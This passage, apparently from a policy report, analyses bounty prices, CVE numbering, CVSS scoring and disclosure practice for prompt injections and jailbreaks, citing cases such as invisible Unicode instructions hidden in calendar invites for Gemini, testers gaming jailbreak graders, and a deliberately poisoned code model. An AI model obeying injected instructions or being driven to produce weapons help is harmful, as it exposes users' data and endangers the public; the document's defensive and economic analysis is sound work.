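The exceptional base award was already $100,000, so only the bonuses raised the maximum. The change is larger for critical flaws. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click by the victim. It would have earned $6,500 before and would now earn $51,577, the $30,000 base award with the same three bonuses. Clubic stresses that both totals are illustrations and that OpenAI has not paid anyone $171,925.

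If OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still has the ceiling it had in March, an indirect injection earns at most $7,500, a quarter of the base award for a critical bug in the company's ordinary bug bounty. OpenAI may transfer reports between the two programmes, so an injection that led to a full account takeover might earn the higher rate.

### Why do some injections earn less?

Suppose a vendor thinks there is a chance q that attackers will use a defect, causing harm worth H, and that a repair will remove a share f of that harm. The report is then worth at most

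W = q × H × f.

With invented figures of q = 0.1 and H = $1 million, a report of an ordinary, fully fixable bug is worth up to $100,000 to the vendor. If the bug is an injection and attackers will soon find another wording, f might be 0.1 and the report worth only $10,000. Less harm (a lower H) would also reduce the price. A vendor can also pay much less than W when bugs are abundant, because researchers will send many reports for a smaller reward. The valuation formula for exploit buyers doesn't apply here because a vendor gains from ending an attack, not from using it.

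One way to separate these causes is to compare an injection with an ordinary bug that does the same harm. Meta has the same $130,000 ceiling for both, so it has no visible discount for injection. OpenAI has a much higher ceiling for a bug that gives away a user's account than for an injection that steals a user's data, though each may need the victim to open one page. Part of that gap could still be due to harm, because control of an account is usually worse than one leak, and an ordinary bug may work every time.

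Microsoft's table allows a fairer comparison because every row uses the same severity levels. A critical case of inference manipulation earns $8,000, while a critical code injection earns $30,000. Cross-site scripting, an old flaw in which a website runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser, also earns $8,000. Programmers know how to fix that flaw, so the lower award doesn't seem to be a penalty for defects without a complete fix. Microsoft pays the same for prompt injection as for a common web bug, perhaps because it expects many reports of both.

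The Chrome change is the best evidence that abundance alone can lower a price. Google cut some awards for memory errors in Chrome by 90% in 2026, although the errors were no less harmful than before and Google can still fix them. Whether injections are similarly abundant depends on the model. In the Gray Swan contest, people found thousands of successful attacks, but only 44 worked against Claude Opus 4.5. If abundance is keeping injection awards low, vendors will probably have to raise them as their models become harder to attack. Vendors could publish how many injection reports they receive and how many are duplicates. A high share of duplicates would suggest that people are finding the same few attacks, while thousands of distinct attacks would suggest that each fix removes little of the danger.

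The lack of a fix clearly affects which reports vendors accept, since OpenAI and Microsoft have written it into their rules. Its effect on the size of awards is less certain. Meta offers the most for injection and says it built Muse to limit what an agent can do after a successful injection. An injection that still harms a user has therefore got past a barrier in the surrounding software, which engineers may be able to repair properly. Google's bonus for defeating MiraclePtr rewards the same kind of finding. But Meta was launching an agent that requests access to people's inboxes, and a large bounty is good publicity. The $90,000 award also went to an attack whose reported remedy was a better classifier.

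Vendors could use their own records to test whether prompt injection reports earn less because the flaw lacks a complete fix. They would compare past injection awards for reports of the same severity, separating reports that led to changes in ordinary code from those that led to retrained models or classifiers. If the reports that led to code changes earned much more, the lack of a complete fix would be a good explanation for the lower prices. Vendors would also have to count reports that earned nothing because no discrete fix existed, since a comparison of awards would miss them.

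## What do developers and intermediaries pay for jailbreaks?

Most of the programmes that pay for prompt injections do not pay for jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI's public programmes also exclude them, but OpenAI and Anthropic each run a private programme that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a few very powerful jailbreaks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, buys jailbreaks of other companies' models for $500 to $1,000.

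### Google's three reasons

In 2024, Google said it had left jailbreaks out of its bounty partly because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. This reasoning is fair when somebody gets a chatbot to swear, but instructions for a nerve agent could harm people who have never used the chatbot. Counting the accounts an attacker could reach would miss that harm. A developer can instead measure how much dangerous information a jailbreak gets out of the model, as Anthropic has done.

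Google's second reason, and the hardest of the three to answer, was that duplicates are hard to identify, which is a problem when only the first reporter gets paid. The usual test is whether one code change would fix both reports, but often there is no code to change. A vendor could reasonably count the 63 versions of one template from the Gray Swan contest as one attack or as several. The vendor could train its filter on the first report and then check whether the filter also stops the second. But the second reporter's pay would then depend on how well the vendor had trained the filter, and poor training would leave more jailbreaks to pay for.

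The third was that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible. The number of possible wordings probably is infinite, but a report can still be worth buying if it helps the vendor make the next jailbreak harder to find. Google has since said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. An endless supply is a bigger problem for the vendor's budget, since a thousand variants at $1,000 each would cost $1 million. The vendor can limit the cost by offering a single prize or setting an end date.

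Google also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates. Because grants don't pay for each finding, Google could fund this research before solving either problem.

### Making a jailbreak payable

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their large rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrates on these. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without scientific training can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they would need reliable and detailed answers to almost every question. Suppose a process has ten steps and a jailbreak has a 60 percent chance of producing a full answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about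 0.6 percent. The chance would be higher for someone who could try again or fill a gap from a textbook.

To test for a universal jailbreak, the developer gives invited testers a fixed list of dangerous questions and asks for one method that gets answers to all of them. Anthropic uses a language model to turn answers from a model without safeguards into a checklist of key information. A jailbroken answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as well on the checklist as the answers from the model without safeguards.

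This design addresses many of Google's concerns. The questions give the developer a way to measure harm, awarding the prize to the first success avoids the need for a rule about duplicates, and an end date limits the cost. OpenAI also requires the jailbreak to work from a "clean chat", so its reviewers can start with the same context as the tester.

The table shows how the offers have changed. Anthropic's terms come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI's terms come from its *Bio bug bounty*, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a 2026 announcement.

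| Programme | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first private campaign, two months | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, private campaign, ended May 2025 | A universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
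| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for one prompt, $10,000 for several |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, testing from September 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for one prompt, $10,000 for several |
| Anthropic, continuing private programme, rules of March 2026 | A fixed set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app, ended July 2026 | Five questions on biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
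| OpenAI, continuing private programme, GPT-5.6 onwards | OpenAI's set biology challenge | $50,000 |

Both companies now accept reports all year, but they still use fixed questions and invited testers. Anthropic now pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so it now has to decide what counts as a duplicate.

OpenAI doubled its reward for universal jailbreaks in July 2026 without announcing whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. These jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or OpenAI may value finding them more as its models become more capable in biology.

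The price of a jailbreak also depends on what it gets the model to help with. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic lets anyone report jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, but pays nothing for the reports. It began accepting them after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over one such jailbreak.

### Anthropic's first two challenges

For its first campaign, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, and about 183 of them actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated from computer logs and self-reports that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions.

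Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the payment for a report rose with the number of questions it answered. Almost $3,000 of this went to testers for filling in surveys about their hours. The rest comes to about $19.50 per hour of work.

One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but the tester had benefited from an ordinary bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. In many of the other high-scoring reports, testers exploited the grading by rewording questions until they sounded harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to contain many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest, so Anthropic probably paid for some jailbreaks that posed little danger.

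The safeguards in that campaign were also too strict for a real product, since they would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack what seems to have been a more practical version. The challenge lasted a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants (one of them a team) succeeded in the last two.

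Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer. The advertised prizes came to $30,000, but Anthropic paid $55,000 so that all four got something. That is about $15 an hour across all the entrants. The expected pay is poor, so skilled people presumably enter such contests partly for practice or reputation.

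The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, whereas it would normally have updated them as it noticed successful attacks.

### What does it show when nobody wins?

Anthropic has continued to test new versions of its safeguards with paid testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for four versions. In the paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

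| Safeguards | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| As above, but the first stage reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None in 1,736 hours |

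The evidence that the newest system is the safest is weak because it received the fewest queries, 198,000. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If each query had the same independent chance of producing one, testers would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. They would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. In practice one tester may send thousands of queries while refining a single attack, which makes the evidence even weaker than these figures suggest.

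The number of hours is more informative. If testers need m hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the chance that they find none in T hours is

P = e^(−T/m).

With T = 1,736, this chance is 5 percent when m is about 580, so testers like these probably need at least 580 hours for each universal jailbreak. The 27 hours in the table's first row is a different measure because it counts only the time of people who succeeded.

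At 580 hours per success, Anthropic's $35,000 reward would pay about $60 an hour, or less if the true average is longer. Some capable people may therefore not bother to look, and others may refuse to sign the confidentiality agreements that both companies require. Even if no participant wins, an attacker with more money or time might still find a universal jailbreak.

Paid testers sent 569,000 queries to the third system in the table, which is one of Anthropic's, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

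The developer also decides who has won. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade reports by rules that outsiders often can't see, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Anthropic did announce and pay for the four successes of February 2025. But when a developer reports no winners, readers have to trust its grading as well as its safeguards.

### How much expert time does a jailbreak take?

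The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares two leading systems released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, measuring how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

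The time a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters most.

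These figures cover systems released by October 2025 and may be out of date, since both safeguards and attackers' tools have improved since then. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a recent universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

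At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, 7 hours of an expert's work costs $2,100 and 10 minutes costs $50. A buyer who can hire the expert has no reason to pay much more for a finished jailbreak, which may help explain why people on criminal forums describe jailbreaks as cheap. OpenAI offers $50,000 for one partly because a prize has to attract many people who will win nothing. Most outsiders would also need more than 7 hours, because the institute's staff are specialists who often work with the developers.

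### Mozilla buys jailbreaks of other companies' models

Mozilla launched its bounty programme, 0DIN, in June 2024. Most bounty programmes cover the sponsor's own products, but 0DIN lists 41 named models from other organisations, including 12 from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic. It advertises four reward levels, from $500 to $15,000. 0DIN's *Program Scope* gives prices for findings about models, and its applications page gives prices for findings about agents and other products that act through a model.

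| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| A model reveals its system prompt | $100 |
| A model gives a forbidden answer | $500 to $1,000 |
| A model's code-running tool escapes its restrictions | $2,500 |
| An attacker plants harmful or misleading content in what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| An attacker obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) | $15,000 |
| An application discloses private data | $1,000 to $5,000 |
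| An application changes or deletes data | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| An application runs an attacker's code or commands | $5,000 to $15,000 |

The $100 reward may exist only on paper, because 0DIN marks system prompts as "N/A" for every model on its list.

An attack that makes an agent run commands can earn 15 times as much as the best jailbreak. Eddings explains that the worst result of manipulating a model's output is usually forbidden text, while manipulating an agent can expose data or damage files. 0DIN won't pay for an attack on an agent if the victim has to paste in the attacker's prompt. It pays most for attacks that need no action from the victim and work on several companies' products.

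Since March 2026, 0DIN has required a jailbreak to work in at least two of the categories it tests, such as weapons of mass destruction and copyright violation, up from one. Eddings argues that a jailbreak confined to one subject probably exploits a small gap in the model's training, which the vendor can easily close, while a broader one points to a deeper weakness. This is plausible, but Eddings gives no data on how long each kind keeps working. The numbers of vendors, models and categories affected also make up 70 percent of the score 0DIN gives a jailbreak, and the quality of the answers makes up the rest.

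Anthropic and OpenAI want nearly the opposite. A jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in OpenAI's biology challenge, but worked on no other subject, could earn $50,000 from OpenAI and might not qualify for payment from 0DIN. OpenAI wants to know whether its best safeguards can fail where failure would be most dangerous, while 0DIN needs findings that many customers will pay for.

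### Selling the same report many times

0DIN sells access to the reports it collects. In mid-2026 or later, its *Public Disclosures* listed 61 public reports and offered access to 601 more. Customers can see reports "hundreds of days" before the public does, and 0DIN says vendors use the same reports to fix their systems.

If all 662 reports were jailbreaks bought at the current rates, 0DIN would have spent between $331,000 and $662,000. The real sum could be quite different, since 0DIN may have paid nothing for some reports, and others may concern more expensive flaws. 0DIN can sell each report repeatedly, so a $1,000 jailbreak sold to 50 customers costs it $20 per customer.

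Unlike an exploit broker's customers, who need secrecy, 0DIN's customers can use a report for defence. For example, a bank that has built a chatbot on another company's model can't retrain the model, but it can test the jailbreak on its chatbot and adjust its own filters. The bank loses little if the vendor and other customers have the same report. However, a customer may have a working jailbreak for months before the public learns of it, so 0DIN has to be careful about whom it sells to.

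### Do intermediaries solve the duplicate problem?

0DIN still has to decide whether it has already bought a newly submitted jailbreak. The two-category rule removes narrow jailbreaks but doesn't help with two broad ones that differ mainly in wording. Because its prices are low, paying twice for the same jailbreak costs 0DIN at most an extra $1,000, while OpenAI could lose $50,000.

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so five people might report the same technique to five developers, and each developer would think it was new. An intermediary such as 0DIN could recognise it as one technique and pay once.

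0DIN can reduce duplication between developers, but it passes any duplicates it misses on to the customers who buy its reports. The 601 hidden reports could describe hundreds of techniques or a few dozen in many wordings, and a customer can't easily tell which before paying. This matters to a customer who wants to train a filter, because He and colleagues found that a large collection of similar attacks can be less useful than a smaller, more varied one.

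Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and pay rewards from a fund to which developers contribute. It would also need a rule for duplicates. For example, it could retrain its own filter on every jailbreak it accepts and pay only for submissions that get past it. Rewards would then not depend on how well any one developer had repaired its model. The filter would sometimes block a new technique because its wording resembled an old one, so reporters would need a way to appeal.

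## How are these defects numbered, scored and disclosed?

An ordinary bug like the one in curl gets a CVE number, a severity score and a public advisory. Some prompt injections, including EchoLeak, have been through the same process. This process suits an injection that harms users of one product that its vendor can change, but it is much less suitable for jailbreaks and for weaknesses that many products share.

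### Which defects get a number?

The CVE Program authorises organisations called numbering authorities to assign numbers to vulnerabilities. The authority that decides first is usually the vendor. Under the rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, an authority can't refuse a number simply because the product uses AI. It should also assign one "whether or not a Fix is available", so a vendor has no good reason to refuse a number for a prompt injection just because nobody can fix the underlying weakness.

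The defect must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. An injection that sends somebody's files to a stranger has one, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write an insult doesn't. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the instructions could help to kill people but don't give the user access to anyone else's data or computer. The developer's ban on such answers is arguably a security policy that the jailbreak violates, but many vendors treat the ban as a safety matter instead.

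Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Without this rule, every rewording that fooled an injection classifier might need its own number. The rule makes an exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques, and someone could argue that this covers the classifiers that adaptive attackers beat more than 90 percent of the time. According to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group made a similar distinction in its early conclusions. Injections that merely evade detection would generally get no number, while those that cause a familiar kind of harm, such as exposing personal data, could get one.

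Each entry in the catalogue also names a type of weakness from a companion list, the *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Prompt injection was added to that list in 2024, according to the copy from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre. The list defines it as a flaw in how a product builds its prompts, and notes that indirect injections and jailbreaks may belong under other types.

The type can also cover bugs that engineers can fix completely. In August 2026, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools received the number CVE-2026-78379. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how a crafted prompt could make an agent run code without asking its user for consent. The agent could send its request through a second tool, with a setting that turned off the consent request. Version 0.8.5 fixes this flaw, although the model may still follow the crafted prompt.

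### Why do numbers go to products?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. The first is whether the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether a number would help users of this particular model or just repeat that all models are open to a certain kind of attack. NVIDIA thinks the answers nearly always count against assigning one. It compares the model to a database in an SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passed on a dangerous query. The AI working group of the CVE Board, which manages the rules, similarly told the Board that most issues arise in applications (CVE Board, 2025).

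This is sensible for an email assistant, because its developer, unlike the model's, can remove its ability to send mail. But the comparison with SQL is imperfect, because an application developer can use parameterised queries to make a database safe from injection, and no equivalent exists for language models.

NVIDIA's second question also deserves a less confident answer. Models differ a lot in how often they follow injected instructions, and old attacks worked about a third as often on Gemini 3 Pro as on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference would matter to a company choosing a model, but a CVE entry lists versions as affected or unaffected, and both of these models are affected. A published attack success rate would be more useful to the company than a CVE number.

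NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training. The harmful behaviour then belongs to a particular file, which users can identify and delete. The CVE rules also let authorities assign CVE numbers to maliciously modified products. The open-weight model that Katie Paxton-Fear trained to write vulnerable code would be a good candidate for a number if somebody distributed it.

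### One number or dozens?

Products that share faulty code share one CVE number. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own number if the other product can be used securely. If it can't, one number covers them all.

Whether prompt injection defects get separate numbers or share one depends on the agent's job. A developer can build a fairly secure agent to pay a known supplier each month by locking its plan in advance, as CaMeL does, so a rival agent that can be hijacked while doing the same job should get its own number. But nobody has a reliably secure way to build an agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox, which suggests a single number for the model, or even for language models in general. An authority that is unsure whether a secure way exists should assign separate numbers.

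Flaws in ordinary software have also been numbered inconsistently. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* compares two flaws involving HTTP/2, a standard for sending web pages. One received a single number for the standard, even though it affected many products, while the other led to dozens of numbers for individual products. The Gray Swan contest template that worked on nine models could plausibly receive one number, nine or none.

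Incomplete fixes also make vulnerabilities hard to count, because the authority may assign a new number or keep the old one. ZombieAgent, which got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, could be counted as a new vulnerability or as the unfixed part of ShadowLeak. The number of catalogue entries is therefore a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities exist.

### Silent changes to a hosted service

CVE numbers are most useful to people who have an update to install. When a vendor repairs a hosted assistant, everybody gets the repair at once, so the vendor may see no reason to announce it. The CVE rules say that a numbering authority should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires other people to act or assess a risk. But the vendor itself often judges whether a flaw qualifies. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the rules forbid it to assign a number.

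Customers may need this information even when they have nothing to install. If a company's assistant was vulnerable to data theft in May, the company may want to check its logs for signs that files were stolen, and its staff may need to delete false notes from the assistant's memory.

The catalogue has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, and an entry can identify the affected product by date instead of version. The format therefore doesn't prevent a vendor from publishing an entry that states when an assistant was vulnerable and what customers should check.

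### Scoring one injection

A flaw in GitLab, software for storing and managing programming projects, let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (a note or task in a project). CIRCL's copy of the CVE catalogue lists the flaw, CVE-2024-3303, with a CVSS score of 6.4 out of 10, or Medium.

Version 3.1 of CVSS builds this score from two parts. The first is the impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which cover reading data, changing it, and keeping the system running. GitLab's flaw rates high for the first two, worth 0.56 each, and zero for the third:

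Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)] = 5.18.

The second part measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. It multiplies values for where the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another user has to take part. The attack works over a network (0.85), has high complexity (0.44) and needs an ordinary account (0.62). The final score implies that it also needs another user's participation (0.62):

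Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18.

The sum is 6.36, which CVSS rounds up to 6.4.

The high rating for integrity is odd, because the description mentions only reading. Without that rating, the score would be 4.8. Two of the other ratings depend on questions that CVSS wasn't designed to answer. The table shows how they affect the score if everything else stays the same.

| Attack complexity | User interaction | Score | Rating |
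|---|---|---|---|
| High | Required | 6.4 | Medium |
| High | None | 6.8 | Medium |
| Low | Required | 7.3 | High |
| Low | None | 8.1 | High |

Attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect the attack to work every time, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works half the time and one that works 1 percent of the time should presumably both be rated high, so the metric can't distinguish them. It also doesn't account for scale, so an unreliable injection scores lower even when the attacker can send the same text to thousands of assistants.

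The effort of finding an injection is also hard to score. An attacker might spend a week writing an email that works, then a few seconds sending it to each new victim. A reviewer will rate the effort high if they consider the time spent writing the email, but may rate it low if they consider the time needed to reuse it.

The user interaction metric was meant for cases such as a person opening a malicious file. An assistant's user may only ask a question about work, and the software then finds the attacker's text by itself. Microsoft counted this as no interaction when it scored EchoLeak 9.3, while GitLab's score implies that its flaw needed some. Whether interaction is needed can also depend on a setting. An injected email needs no help from the user if the agent checks the inbox in the background, but it needs a click if the agent needs approval for every action.

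Reviewers also disagree about how to score ordinary bugs, as they did with curl's password flaw. But two careful reviewers could agree on all the facts about an injection and still score it differently, one at 6.4 and the other at 8.1.

### What do newer scoring schemes add?

CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, fixes part of this. It distinguishes passive interaction, such as ordinary use of a product, from active interaction, such as dismissing a warning. Asking an assistant a question would probably count as passive. It also has a separate metric for attacks that depend on conditions at the time, including those an attacker may have to repeat. But this metric too has only two values, so it can't express a success rate.

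OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, is developing a system for AI agents called AIVSS. A 2025 draft scores ten traits of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, its use of tools and memory, and how unpredictable it is. The total, from 0 to 10, is averaged with the CVSS score and then multiplied by a factor for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw:

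AIVSS = (CVSS + agent score) / 2 × threat factor.

With a threat factor of 1, GitLab's score of 6.4 would become 4.2 in a simple assistant with an agent score of 2, and 7.7 in a very autonomous agent with a score of 9. This difference is important because the same injection can do more harm through an agent with more power. However, the CVSS score may already count some of that power in its impact ratings. Unpredictability also raises the agent score, but it can lower the CVSS score by making the attack more complex.

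Microsoft's severity classification for AI is simpler and rates an injection by what it lets the attacker do. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without any interaction, and Important if the user has to do something first. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. Reviewers don't have to estimate how hard the attack was to find, but the ratings still depend on how "interaction" is defined and don't account for how often the attack works.

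To judge an injection, a customer needs to know how often it works, under what conditions, and what the agent was able to do. None of these schemes includes that information, but a vendor could publish it alongside any score.

### Why a 90-day deadline assumes a fix

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that people can install the update. The deadline stops vendors from ignoring reports, and it works because a vendor can avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw.

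If no complete fix exists, the vendor can't avoid having the flaw published without one. Publication also does more lasting damage, because a prompt injection technique may keep working for years, whereas attackers can use a published bug in ordinary software only until the vendor fixes it.

A deadline can still be useful if it applies to something the vendor can do, such as blocking one way that data gets out. OpenAI repaired both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent within the usual 90 days. The extra 30 days make less sense for a hosted product, though they could give people time to find false notes the attack left behind.

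The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. It reasons that people can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. This can be true of an injection, since a company can disconnect an assistant from its email, but it is rarely true of a jailbreak, because the people at risk from a weapon made with a chatbot's help can't do anything to the chatbot.

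### What should a researcher publish?

When a researcher publishes a full attack, anyone can check the claim and test their own products. People can also copy the attack, as players of the Tensor Trust game did with attacks that had beaten them.

The researcher could instead describe the method and withhold the attack text. This stops people who can only copy and paste, but not skilled attackers. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 published jailbreak methods, so a good description can be enough to reproduce an attack. Withholding the text also makes it harder for outsiders to check the researcher's claim or the vendor's fix.

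Publishing only the class of attack is safer still, but people often learn nothing new from it. Security teams have known since 2023 that hidden text in a web page can redirect a chatbot. A company reading another general warning can't tell whether its assistant is affected. General warnings are more useful when the class is new, because developers can start looking for examples in their products.

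A researcher can also tell every affected developer privately, which makes sense for attacks that work on many models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest often worked on the other models too, so reporting them only to Anthropic would have left a dozen models exposed. But finding the right contact at each company takes a lot of work, and every extra recipient could leak the attack. The researcher also has to decide how long to wait for the slowest developer.

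These options can be combined. For an injection, a reasonable plan would be to tell the affected developers first, then publish the method, its success rate and the features that users can turn off. The exact text could stay private until each developer has blocked the route, except for people who need it to test a product. The case for withholding the text indefinitely is stronger for a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, because publishing it does little to help potential victims.

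### The policies of 264 vendors

All of this assumes that the vendor has a way to receive reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 companies that make products with substantial AI capabilities and found that 96 of them (36 percent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40 percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address.

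Only 48 vendors (18 percent) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model developers were the most likely to do so, at 48 percent. Eight percent of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of defect. The table gives a selection.

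| Defect | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its weights) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors were most willing to accept a report when their policy described the harm rather than the method. A report of "unauthorised access to data" was always acceptable, even if a prompt injection caused the access. A researcher with a working injection would therefore do well to mention the stolen file in the first sentence of the report.

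Eight vendors said they excluded certain reports because the demonstrable impact was too small, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the failure wasn't reproducible, and four because the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch the defect. Vendors thus cited the lack of clear harm more often than the lack of a fix, though they may not want to admit in public that they can't fix a defect.

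The vendors fell into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain how they handle AI reports. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed rules or examples. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI products or defects to their ordinary lists, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors, the largest group, accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

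A vendor may fix an AI vulnerability even if its disclosure policy has no AI terms. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did this with a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Researchers can't count on such fixes, though, and some may not bother to report flaws.

Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI defects, 20 paid the same for them as for other bugs. Nine paid more than they did for most ordinary bugs of similar severity and four paid less, so the programmes did not generally pay less for AI defects.

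The study stops in August 2025, and some large vendors have changed their rules since. OpenAI, for example, then had a separate, unpaid channel but now pays for some injections. The study also could not include private programmes. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 that address AI, not the 48 the paper gives. The paper also dates Asana's first policy on prompt injection to both March and June 2020, more than two years before Simon Willison proposed the term. At least one of these dates must be wrong, and probably both are, which weakens the paper's conclusion that vendors responded fairly quickly to injection.

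### When the vendor says it isn't a bug

Google rejected a vulnerability report that the security firm FireTail sent it in September 2025. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a code, includes some characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model can read. FireTail said an attacker could use them to hide instructions for Gemini. For example, a calendar invitation could look normal to its recipient while hidden text gave Gemini a false description of the meeting or its organiser.

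Google decided to take no action. It told FireTail that this was not a security bug because an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering (tricking a person into doing something). This is partly reasonable, since anyone can put a lie in a calendar invitation using ordinary letters, and a false summary does no damage until the user believes it.

FireTail replied that victims can't spot a trick in invisible text. Careful people often notice a suspicious invitation, but here they would see only Gemini's summary, which they have more reason to trust. FireTail also warned that an assistant with access to a mailbox could receive hidden instructions to search it. In FireTail's tests, the attack failed against ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, apparently because they cleaned the input first.

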